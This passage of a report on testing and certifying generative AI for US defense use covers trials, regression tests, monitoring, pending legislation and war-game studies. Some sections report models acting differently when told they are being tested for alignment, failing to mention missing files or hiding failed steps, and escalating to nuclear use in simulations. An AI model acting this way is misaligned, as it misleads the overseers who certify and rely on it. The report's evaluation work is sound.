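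The human score suggests that present practice can be poor, but the test conditions probably lowered it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that organizers had deliberately given crews unfamiliar problems under heavy time pressure. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company that made the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing material for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

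Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the 97% is based on. If it was 29 out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%, while 291 out of 300 would be a much firmer result. The Air Force also highlighted the best of several tools, and the top score in a group is usually partly due to luck.

A more basic limitation is that the 97% and 48% scores compare a machine with people. The Air Force says that humans will make the final decisions, so it most needs to measure the quality of the plans people choose with a tool's help. A tool that scores 97% could lead to worse decisions than its score suggests if crews stopped looking for its errors.

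In May 2026, the Air Force tested three linked tools in an exercise called MASH. One tool identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote courses of action. An officer said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team had needed up to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now finish five or six in the same time. But the team had also had a week of practice by then. If half of the crews had started with the tools, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

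A later DASH compared runs with and without tools and measured how each step of the process went, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The account quotes favorable conclusions about operators' mental workload but gives no error rates.

The Air Force's DASH experiments use real battle managers, keep them busy with a realistic workload and measure a human baseline, all of which are difficult to do. If the Air Force also planted errors in the recommendations, changed the order of the runs and scored the crews' final choices blind, DASH would be close to the trial an office needs for plan options.

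### Time savings in office trials

Governments have run much larger trials of office assistants, mostly of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a chat model inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The figures that get the most attention are usually staff's own estimates of their savings.

Britain gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees in late 2024, according to the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and BABL AI's *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* repeats this figure. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* reports that participants in an Australian trial estimated they saved around an hour a day on summarizing, writing first drafts and searching for information.

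Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft Copilot using diaries, interviews and observed exercises as well as usage data, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. It found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on writing. People took longer to schedule meetings and make images, partly because some took on work they would not have done without the tool. The evaluation found no evidence that Copilot improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*.

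Staff may still have saved the 26 minutes and spent them on things the evaluation did not detect. Finding no evidence of a gain doesn't show that there was none. The department's sample was also limited. About 70% of its 1,000 licenses went to volunteers, and only about 300 people agreed to let the department analyze their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

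Medical research provides another reason to time tasks rather than rely on users' impressions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials with real patients, many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians edited nearly all of the drafts before sending them. A draft can make a task feel easier, perhaps because starting is the unpleasant part, without making it much shorter. The same caution applies to Emil Michael's estimate of the time saved on congressional reports.

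A test also needs to report time and errors together, because an office can trade one for the other. Suppose an inspection summary takes an hour by hand and 40 minutes with the assistant, including a quick check that catches 40% of serious errors. If ten more minutes of checking raised the catch rate to 70%, the office would still save ten minutes per summary, and half as many serious errors would get through.

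## Retesting after model changes and monitoring in service

Suppose the travel assistant passes its question set, red-team attacks and staff trial in March, and an official approves it for travel questions. By June the vendor may have replaced the model, CDAO may have added documents to the search index, and staff may be asking about an allowance introduced since March. The office has to work out which March results still hold, and needs a way to detect unannounced changes.

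GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how federal agencies buy AI, describes "model drift" as decreasing reliability over time. The term can be misleading for chat models, because a language model does not usually change as people use it. If an assistant gets worse, it is probably because someone replaced one of its parts, its documents went out of date, or its users began asking different questions.

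### What can change after approval

| Change | Notice the office needs | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the switch, the vendor's own test results | All question sets and red-team attacks for each approved use |
| Standing instructions | The new text, or at least the date and purpose of the change | A sample from each question set, plus refusals and omissions |
| Search index | Documents added, removed or replaced | Questions whose answers depend on those documents, and the outdated-file traps |
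| Tools | What the tool can read, send or change | Prompt injection, and a new use-case record |
| Safety filters | Which subjects the filter now treats differently | Refusal questions and red-team attacks |
| What users ask | None, because no vendor can announce it | New questions drawn from recent requests |

A vendor can update a model without changing the product's name, so "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" in a test record does not identify the model that was tested. Some products also send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a better one. If the vendor changes how the product sorts requests, a travel question may go to a different model even though neither model has changed.

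Vendors often treat their standing instructions as trade secrets and may not want to reveal them. Knowing when and why the instructions changed would still help testers. For example, if testers knew that a change was meant to shorten the assistant's answers, they could check whether it now leaves out the warning that a trip needs prior approval.

Filters need retesting after a change because a stricter filter may block legitimate questions, such as those about travel to a war zone, and a looser one may let through attacks that previously failed.

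To check whether users are asking about different things, a clerk can sort 200 recent questions by topic and compare them with the test set. If 15% are about the new allowance and the test set has no questions about it, the March score does not cover that share of the work.

The office can also watch for unannounced changes by running the same 50 questions every night. If the assistant normally gets two wrong and one night gets nine wrong, someone should ask the vendor and CDAO what changed.

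### What the contract has to allow

A vendor may not have to give any of this notice unless the contract requires it. GAO auditors examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found several where missing contract terms caused problems.

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for natural disasters. They used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. This limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The agency has since retired the tool, though the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does not give the reason.

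Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes imagery to find potential targets, started without well-defined requirements because the department wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

The closest civilian counterpart to GenAI.mil is USAi, a platform of chat models run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. GSA officials run a set of tests on the leading models and compare the results over time. They told the auditors they need these comparisons to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

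The 13 cases do not represent all federal purchases, and the auditors mostly relied on officials' accounts of their difficulties. The audit is good evidence that weak contract terms can prevent retesting, but it does not measure how much better an assistant performs when the terms are strong.

For the travel assistant, useful terms might include:

- 30 days' notice of a new model version, with an exception for urgent security fixes;
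- a version number in the log beside every answer;
- a period when testers can use the old and new versions side by side;
- a right to run the office's own tests at any time;
- access to the old version for 90 days after the switch.

The travel office cannot negotiate these terms itself because the department buys the product centrally. It would have to ask CDAO, which could obtain them for every office on the portal.

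OMB memorandum M-25-22, the White House guidance on buying AI, supports some of these requests. It calls for agencies to be able to monitor and evaluate an AI system regularly throughout its life, using test data that the vendor cannot see. But offices have little help writing the contract clauses. According to GAO, the Defense Department and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, so an office that finds an effective clause has no routine way to share it. The department agreed to fix this.

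### Controlling when a change arrives

An office can delay a change by keeping the model at a fixed version. The March results then remain valid for longer, at least for the model itself, but staff miss improvements. If a new version would cut the travel assistant's error rate from 5% to 3%, waiting six months would mean about 100 extra wrong answers at 10,000 questions a year. An old version may also remain open to attacks that the vendor has blocked in the new one, and the vendor will eventually retire it or charge more to keep it running.

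A trial release gives the new version to a small group first, preferably chosen at random. This works well for the whole portal. If 1% of its half-million near-daily users each asked one question, testers would have 5,000 answers in a day. It works less well for the travel office, which gets about 385 questions in two weeks, because a 5% trial would cover only about 19 of them. In any trial release, colleagues may also get different answers to the same question, and the trial group bears the risk of any new fault.

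A small office could instead send copies of real questions to the new version without showing anyone the answers. All 385 questions then become test items, and no traveler can act on a bad answer from the new version. But this doubles the computing bill for those two weeks, and it does not show how staff respond to the new version.

If the new version is worse, the office can roll back to the old one, provided someone has paid to keep it ready. The office should practice the switch beforehand. If staff rewrote agents' instructions for the new version, those agents may work badly on the old one. Rolling back also doesn't correct answers that travelers have already used. To find and correct those, the office needs logs that record which version wrote each answer.

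Finally, an approval can have an expiry date, so that a product is retested even if no single change seemed large enough to require it. Specialists take 50 hours to mark 1,000 answers, so renewing an approval every six months takes 100 hours of their time a year for each product. Retesting three products every month would take 1,800 hours a year, or about one full-time job. If specialists read only 260 answers per test and a grader model handles the rest, as described earlier, monthly retesting would take them 468 hours a year.

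An expiry date on an approval works only if staff stop using the assistant when the date passes. If officials routinely extend approvals without a test, staff will reasonably assume that someone has checked the assistant when nobody has.

### A regression test on 1,000 questions

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. Suppose the office gives the same 1,000 travel questions to the old and new versions and gets these results:

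| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 930 | 40 | 970 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has fallen by 1.5 percentage points, from 97% to 95.5%. The observed error rate of 4.5% (45 errors in 1,000) is still below the 5% limit, but it is too high to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is also below the limit.

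Statisticians often use McNemar's test for paired results like these. It ignores the 935 questions on which the versions were both right or both wrong, and uses only the 65 on which they differed. If the new version were as likely to fix a question as to break one, those 65 would tend to split about evenly. The test statistic is:

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 ≈ 3.46

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that if the update had no overall effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. An exact version of the test gives about 0.08. Both values are above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the fall in accuracy is not statistically significant.

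The assistant now gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right, which at 10,000 questions a year means about 400 new wrong answers. An official could easily read that result as "no change" and approve the new version, because McNemar's test measures only whether the new version got more questions newly wrong than newly right. If it had also corrected 40 other answers, accuracy would be unchanged and the p-value would be 1, even though the assistant would still get the original 40 questions wrong.

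New errors may also do more harm than old ones. Staff may have learned which questions the assistant answers badly and taken those to the travel office. But a traveler who got a correct answer about rental cars in March has less reason to check the cited paragraph in June.

#### Inspecting the 40 questions

A specialist therefore has to read the 40 questions that the update broke. If they are scattered across routine topics and most of the errors would cost a few dollars, the office might accept the update, especially if some of the 25 fixes correct expensive mistakes.

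Suppose that 30 of the 40 are about moving a family overseas, and that the test set contains 50 such questions. If the old version got 48 of them right and the new one fixed neither of the other two, the new one gets only 18 right. The overall accuracy and the p-value are the same as before, but the assistant is now too unreliable to use for overseas moves. The office could approve the new version for routine travel and send overseas questions to a clerk until the vendor or the office fixes the fault.

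An average across all of OpenAI's alignment tests could have hidden GPT-6.2 Astra's failures to mention missing files in the same way.

Some of the 40 breaks may be due to chance. The office can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 30 questions, 15 in each direction, about 15 of the 40 breaks would probably have appeared without an update.

To find which failures the update caused, testers can run the 40 questions five more times on each version. If the old version gets a question right all five times and the new one gets it wrong all five times, the update almost certainly caused the failure. This takes only 400 runs, but it requires access to the old version, so the contract should include a period when both versions are available.

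The office should decide before the test which breaks would block an update. It might accept up to 20 confirmed minor breaks, for example, but no new error that could cost a traveler more than $1,000. Otherwise, officials eager for the new version will easily explain each break away.

### Which tests fit inside 30 days

The department's January 2026 strategy already aims to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. A House proposal would make that goal law. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the text that a subcommittee put forward in May 2026, tells CDAO to create a framework for the rapid deployment of AI on platforms that serve multiple parts of the department. GenAI.mil clearly fits that description. (The previous year's act also has a section 1512, which is the AI security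 policy described earlier.)

The 30 days are an objective, and the text sets no penalty for missing it. The framework would include adversarial testing and a registry that tracks each system's version history, performance and security status. The registry could show an office when a model has changed, and so when to run a regression test.

The proposal also requires the framework to comply with all existing test and evaluation rules, but few may apply because the department's AI test manual excludes generative AI. CDAO would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update systems, and report to Congress each year on its progress toward the 30-day target. The section requires no similar report on error rates, which would give CDAO a reason to cut tests short.

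Still, a lot of testing fits into 30 days if the office has its questions, attacks and pass marks ready beforehand. One possible schedule is:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Run the 1,000 regression questions, the refusal questions and the stored attacks automatically |
| 4–10 | Specialists inspect the broken questions and check the grader model's marks |
| 8–15 | The red team tries new attacks, mainly on new tools and filters |
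| 11–25 | A small group uses the new version, or it answers copies of real questions |
| 26–30 | An official decides whether each approved use can move to the new version |

This schedule assumes that testers have the government version from the first day. The 30 days begin when the model is released to the public, and the version cleared for sensitive data may arrive later. If it arrives on day 15, there will probably not be enough time for the trial release. Testers could start on the commercial version but would have to repeat any test that depends on filters or other protections that differ between the two. Access before the public release would be better, and the department is a large enough customer to ask for it.

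A full staff trial is too large and slow to repeat after every model change. The one described earlier needed 82 officers in each group, and measuring whether training still helps after three months takes that long. Because a trial's results depend partly on people's habits and working conditions, they should stay useful for longer than a model's score. An office could therefore run a full trial once a year.

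A new model version can change how well staff catch errors, for example if its mistakes are better written. A small check for this would take ten working days, with ten officers each reviewing four drafts a day to reach the 400 drafts needed to estimate the share of errors they catch. The estimate would be rough, because ten officers cannot represent all staff, but it could reveal a large drop.

#### Status in December 2026

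The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill the same month over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version.

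On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward passing the defense bill in one package with stopgap government funding. He said the bill had "come together" and needed a legislative vehicle (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). It is unclear whether the final text will include section 1512, or in what form.

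### Monitoring the assistant in service

Retesting catches faults that the test set covers. To find the rest, the office has to look at real answers after approval.

#### Sampling conversations

Suppose the travel assistant normally gets 4% of questions wrong. Each month, specialists mark a random 200 of its answers and expect to find about eight errors. If the office investigates whenever they find 14 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 32 months. If the true error rate doubles to 8%, the office has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month and a 93% chance within two. Marking the sample takes about ten hours a month.

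The same sample would be poor at detecting rare, serious errors, so the office should add conversations from the riskiest topics, as it did in the test set.

Reading people's conversations raises privacy problems that removing names does not fully solve. A question about moving a family of five from a small base in Norway may identify the sergeant who asked it. The office should limit who can read the sample, exclude medical and legal conversations unless a reviewer has authority to see them, and delete the text once specialists have marked it. It also has to decide what the vendor can see. For USAi, GSA wrote a privacy policy and contract terms that limit vendors' access to conversations.

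Even on an unclassified network, a collection of conversations can raise classification problems because it can be more sensitive than any single conversation in it. One question about flights to a remote airfield reveals little, but 40 in a week might reveal an operation. Samples should therefore stay on the network they came from, and reviewers should take no more than they need.

On secret networks, fewer specialists will have both the clearance and a reason to read the material. A grader model on the same network could mark the answers first, so a few cleared specialists would need to read only the answers it flags and a random sample of the rest. They could then share error counts more widely than the conversations, provided the counts reveal nothing secret.

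#### Why complaints undercount errors

A button for reporting bad answers takes little work to add and is worth having. Users will quickly report an outage, a refusal or a blank answer, and they may find faults that no tester imagined. But users can only report errors they notice, and many won't report even those.

Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions in a year and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Travelers catch 400 of these by opening the cited paragraph, and they report one in ten of the errors they catch. The office then receives 40 complaints, none of them about the 100 errors that travelers missed, which are the most likely to cause harm.

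Complaints can fall even as the assistant becomes more dangerous, so an office that relies on them could mistake a harmful update for a success. Suppose an update leaves the error rate at 5% but makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that travelers catch only half of them. Complaints drop from 40 to 25, while uncaught errors rise from 100 to 250.

User complaints are even less likely to reveal omissions in summaries, because an officer cannot complain about a failed brake test if she does not know the assistant left it out. Random sampling avoids this problem because specialists check answers that nobody has complained about. Records from later in the process can also help. If the finance office rejects more claims after an update, the assistant may be the cause, although the office should first check whether the rules also changed.

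#### Severity and suspension

The office should rate each error by the harm it could plausibly have caused, even if no harm resulted. The examples and responses below are invented.

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An answer is correct but hard to follow | Count it in the monthly sample |
| Moderate | A traveler loses $40 | Correct the claim and add the question to the test set |
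| Serious | A summary omits failed brakes, and a mechanic notices in time | Suspend that use within a day and look for similar errors |
| Critical | An agent emails personnel records outside the department | Suspend every use with that tool at once and tell the vendor and CDAO |

The office might suspend the travel assistant for reasons other than a single error, such as 20 errors in a monthly sample, an unexplained change in the results of the nightly questions, broken citations, or an expired approval. Fourteen errors in the sample would start an investigation, and 20 would stop use while it continued. If the true error rate were 4%, a sample would be very unlikely to contain 20 or more errors by chance.

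Someone needs the authority to suspend a use without calling a meeting, including on weekends. That person's success should not depend on how many people use the assistant. The office also needs a fallback, such as extra clerks on the phones, because suspending the assistant leaves travelers without answers. If the fallback is poor, officials will hesitate to suspend the assistant. Before resuming the use, the office should retest the assistant, including on the error that caused the suspension.

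### Reporting incidents across the department

An office that finds one bad summary may think it is an isolated case, even if 50 other offices have found the same fault. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May text of the defense bill would create a central program to collect such reports. The bill is unfinished, so the future of this section, like that of section 1512, is uncertain.

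The program would cover events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, or materially degrades a mission's performance, as well as near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. It would probably include the brake problem that the mechanic noticed in time, but not a single wrong answer about a meal allowance. It is less clear whether 400 such answers would qualify.

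Under the proposal, an official would sort problem reports by whether they need a response from one office, a program or the whole department. For the most serious reports, the department would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued, which comes close to a suspension rule. The proposal would also protect people who report problems in good faith and give analysts a way to obtain logs quickly.

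The department would send Congress an unclassified report each year from 2027 through 2031, with the number of incidents and the main trends. This could give the public its first official count of AI failures in the department. But like complaints, the count would miss errors that nobody noticed. A rise in the count might also mean only that more people had learned to use the program.

Section 1513, another proposal in the same text, covers AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including operational planning. It would require the department to set rules for fielding systems quickly after material changes to their software, models or data, and for periodically reviewing approved uses. The rules could apply to an assistant that drafts options for a real operation, but would not apply to one that only answers travel questions.

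#### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A separate Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would make vendors report more information. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the bill, which Vincent described in October. It would apply to companies with AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

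Those companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, how they protect the models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody requested. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behavior after discovering that it was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their disclosures were still accurate and complete.

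The reports of worrying behavior would probably be the most useful part for a tester. If a vendor found that a model sometimes hid failed steps, the travel office could add damaged files to its next test rather than wait to discover the problem itself, but only if the department passed the warning on to the people who run the tests. The seven days start only when the vendor knows that a problem is material, which leaves the vendor some room to decide when that is.

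As Vincent describes it, the bill is mainly about security. It does not appear to require notice of an ordinary model update, a new standing instruction or a stricter filter, any of which could break the travel assistant without being a security incident. An office would still need contract terms that require notice of those changes.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers pass it first or add it to the year-end package. If the bill passed in December, the department would have 180 days to write the reporting rules, so the first disclosures would probably not come until well into 2027.

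## Which uses can be approved before broad rollout

After the tests, a named official must decide whether staff may rely on the assistant for a particular use. Certification is that official's recorded judgment that a defined use meets stated pass marks under stated conditions. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to everyone before certifying uses, so its officials can now only certify uses that staff may already have begun. A country that has not yet opened such a portal can still certify uses before opening it.

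### What each body of practice can support

An official can draw on operational test doctrine, CDAO's frameworks and toolkit, and the methods of civilian evaluators.

| What the official must show | Operational test doctrine | CDAO frameworks | Civilian evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Percentage correct on data the developer has never seen, but the AI manual excludes generative AI | Measures that each project chooses for itself | Good methods for sampling, grading and uncertainty, but few defense tasks |
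| Resistance to attack | Tests that include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model | Lists of risks and crowd red-teaming, without a pass mark | The most skilled attackers, usually working on commercial versions |
| Safe use by typical staff | Trials with ordinary users, including whether they notice odd behavior | A separate framework for human users | Good trials, mostly in medicine and office work |
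| Independence of the tester | A test office outside the program | Advice only, so a project may test itself | Varies from government institutes to vendors testing their own models |
| Validity after an update | Criteria for retesting and a plan for monitoring | Questions for managers, without fixed triggers | Regression tests, if the tester still has the old version |

The Department of Defense's AI test manual has the most requirements about users and updates. It also requires testers to support ways of returning a misbehaving system to an earlier version or a safer mode. An office can borrow these requirements for a chat model. The four frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced help an office plan a test, and most of the calculations come from civilian methods.

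Together, these practices could support a claim such as "this version gets fewer than 5% of routine travel questions wrong," but not the claim that GenAI.mil is safe for general use, because nobody has defined the tasks that general use includes. Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), which used language models as one of its two trial cases, called for more study of how to balance results on several tasks with competing goals. For example, an assistant that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse the combat engineer's legitimate ones, and no test can determine how many wrongful refusals to accept in exchange for blocking more dangerous requests.

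These practices also don't establish that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, or that a recommendation to use force is right when experienced commanders disagree about it. An official still has to decide how many missed brake faults an office should tolerate, and answer for that decision.

### Sorting the uses

*US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (Free Press Journal, 2026) listed planning, logistics, administration and mission operations together as work that ChatGPT Mil and Grok would support. These uses need very different evidence. The table sorts ten common uses by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who could catch it.

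| Use | Worst credible consequence | Reversible? | Who can check it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine drafting | An embarrassing memo | Yes | The author, who knows the facts | Approve |
| Summary of supplied text | A missed safety defect | Only if someone notices in time | The user, though omissions are hard to see | Approve for the user's own reading, otherwise with conditions |
| Regulation answer | A rejected claim | Usually | The user, through the cited paragraph | Approve with conditions |
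| Code | Lost or exposed data | Usually, before release | A programmer, with tests | Approve with conditions |
| Report to Congress | Lawmakers act on a false figure | Partly, by correction | Staff with the sources, slowly | Approve with conditions |
| Personnel evaluation | A lost promotion | Rarely | The supervisor, but not the promotion board | Pilot only |
| Intelligence summary | A commander misses a warning | Often not | An analyst who has read every source | Pilot only |
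| Medical advice | Injury or death | Often not | A clinician, imperfectly | Pilot only |
| Operational planning | Deaths | Only in exercises | Planners, who may disagree | Pilot only in exercises, not certifiable for real operations |
| Advice on the use of force | Unlawful killing or a wider war | No | Nobody, by an agreed standard | Not certifiable on present evidence |

"Approve" means staff can start once the model has passed general screening. Approval with conditions also requires a local test and a specific check staff must keep doing. In a pilot, a limited group uses the assistant, and someone who does not rely on the assistant checks every output. These verdicts are judgments about typical cases, and an office's use-case record could justify a different one.

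#### Drafting and summaries

Routine drafting needs the least evidence because the author supplies the facts and can see when the assistant gets them wrong. A rough test is whether the author could have written the text without looking anything up. Drafting an award citation passes if the supervisor supplies the achievements herself, but drafting a background paper on a foreign navy does not.

Official guidance already treats this work as fairly safe. Canada's Department of National Defence lets staff use AI to draft reports and emails and to summarize long reports, as long as the data are unclassified. Staff in the British and Australian office trials seemed to find such help useful, although the size of the time savings is uncertain. An office could approve these uses now and check a random sample of the results.

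Summaries need more care when somebody else will rely on them. An officer who uses a summary to decide whether to read the full report can recover from an omission, but a commander who sees only the summary cannot. MA-Bench found many omissions in models' briefs, so the office needs its own count of missed findings and a check designed to catch them.

#### Regulation answers, code and reports to Congress

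The Canadian guidance is stricter about regulations and says AI cannot replace legal or military advisers in interpreting them. An organization could still give conditional approval to an assistant that only finds and explains rules that plainly apply. The assistant can tell a traveler the meal allowance, but a person should decide whether an unusual trip falls under an exception. Approval should require a local error rate, a test with outdated regulations, and a measurement of how often travelers catch wrong answers. The closest public evidence on catching wrong answers is the dermatology trial, in which supportive citations seemed to make doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer.

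Code is easier to check than prose because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* notes that GenAI.mil can produce software code as well as text. Suppose a logistics clerk asks for a script that totals fuel receipts. She can add up 20 receipts by hand and compare, but she may not notice that the script also overwrites the original file. A sensible approval would let staff run such scripts on copies of their data, and require a programmer's review and the usual security tests before anyone connects one to a live system. The tests should not come from the assistant that wrote the script, because it may repeat its own misunderstanding. Public coding benchmarks help in choosing a model, but they do not measure whether a clerk can spot a dangerous script.

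Each statement in a report to Congress is easy to check, but a report contains many of them. If an assistant gets 1% of statements wrong, a report with 150 statements has only a 22% chance of being free of errors (0.99^150). If staff then catch 90% of the errors, the chance rises to 86%. An office should therefore link every figure to its source and name the person who checked it. The public evidence so far consists of officials' praise for their own reports. The headline of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the instruction "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", which sets no error rate.

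#### Personnel evaluations, intelligence summaries and medical advice

Small Wars Journal acknowledged that using chat models for personnel actions is tempting, and this has recently become easier for Marines. A Marine Corps order of January 2026 barred all personal data from GenAI.mil, according to *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, Semper Admin Portal's guide for Marines. The current authorization, which the portal's staff received on November 29, allows 36 categories of personal data, including names, ranks and military records. A supervisor can now paste in a sergeant's record, but the authorization concerns which data the platform may process and is not evidence that the resulting evaluation is fair.

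To get that evidence, testers could give the assistant the same notes many times, changing only the sergeant's name or sex, and have experienced raters score the drafts blind. They should also count omitted achievements. During a pilot, supervisors could write their own evaluation before seeing the assistant's, so that they notice if it left out a deployment. Until someone publishes such results, the assistant should not write the version that a promotion board reads.

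Intelligence summaries can omit important information, and their sources may be wrong or deceptive. The Canadian guidance says that AI cannot verify critical military intelligence. An early commentary in DefenseScoop complained that analysts had to upload their reports again for every new query on GenAI.mil. An analyst who forgets one file may get a fluent summary that leaves out a warning in that file. A pilot could run the assistant alongside the normal process for several months, with commanders acting only on the analysts' version. Testers could then compare which warnings each version missed.

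For medical advice, the public evidence is better but mixed. In one trial, cardiologists made fewer significant errors with an assistant. In another, planted errors misled doctors trained to use AI. CDAO's medical red-teaming found faults but produced no failure rate. This evidence justifies a pilot with clinicians who examine the patient themselves. It doesn't justify giving the assistant to a medic who has no doctor to consult, because the trials tested doctors. GenAI.mil is also poorly suited to medical advice because users are not allowed to enter health records, so the assistant would often lack the patient's history.

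### War games and the use of force

Mistakes could do the most harm in operational planning and advice on the use of force. Researchers have mostly studied these uses by putting models into simulated crises.

In the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions each day. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models.

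*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined targeting in 90 simulated conflicts with three models that are now old. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A measure of simulated civilian harm also rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a single-question test would have missed.

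In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time and could send misleading signals, and accidents sometimes made their actions more aggressive than they had chosen. The models were willing to use nuclear weapons, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. They never gave way or withdrew, and at most reduced the violence.

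Payne also found that deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. With a deadline, one model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. The percentages are rough because there were so few games, but a tester who had run only open-ended games would have gotten the wrong impression.

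#### Repeating and rewording the question

The largest of these studies shows how unstable the answers can be. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses and chose either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

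Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and two staff officers each ask it once, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that it will recommend a nuclear threat to one and not the other. Neither will know unless they compare answers.

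Models also gave different advice to different countries, choosing nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave models nine fixed rounds of a worsening crisis and asked them for the tenth move, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

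The most troubling result for a certifier comes from Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. He asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 32 versions of a scenario. He then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.8 to almost zero.

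The models' apparent reasons changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin says that none of this proves deception, and his cue was more obvious than most real tests. But an official who relied on the lower scores would have been badly misled about how the models answered without the cue.

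#### What this means for staff use

None of these experiments measured what happens when a staff officer uses GenAI.mil. Most put the model in a leader's role or made it pick from a fixed list, whereas a planner can ask follow-up questions, reject the answer or take it to a colleague. The lists may also have pushed models toward extremes. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

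Their benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been calmer. Payne reports that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Those models are now several generations old.

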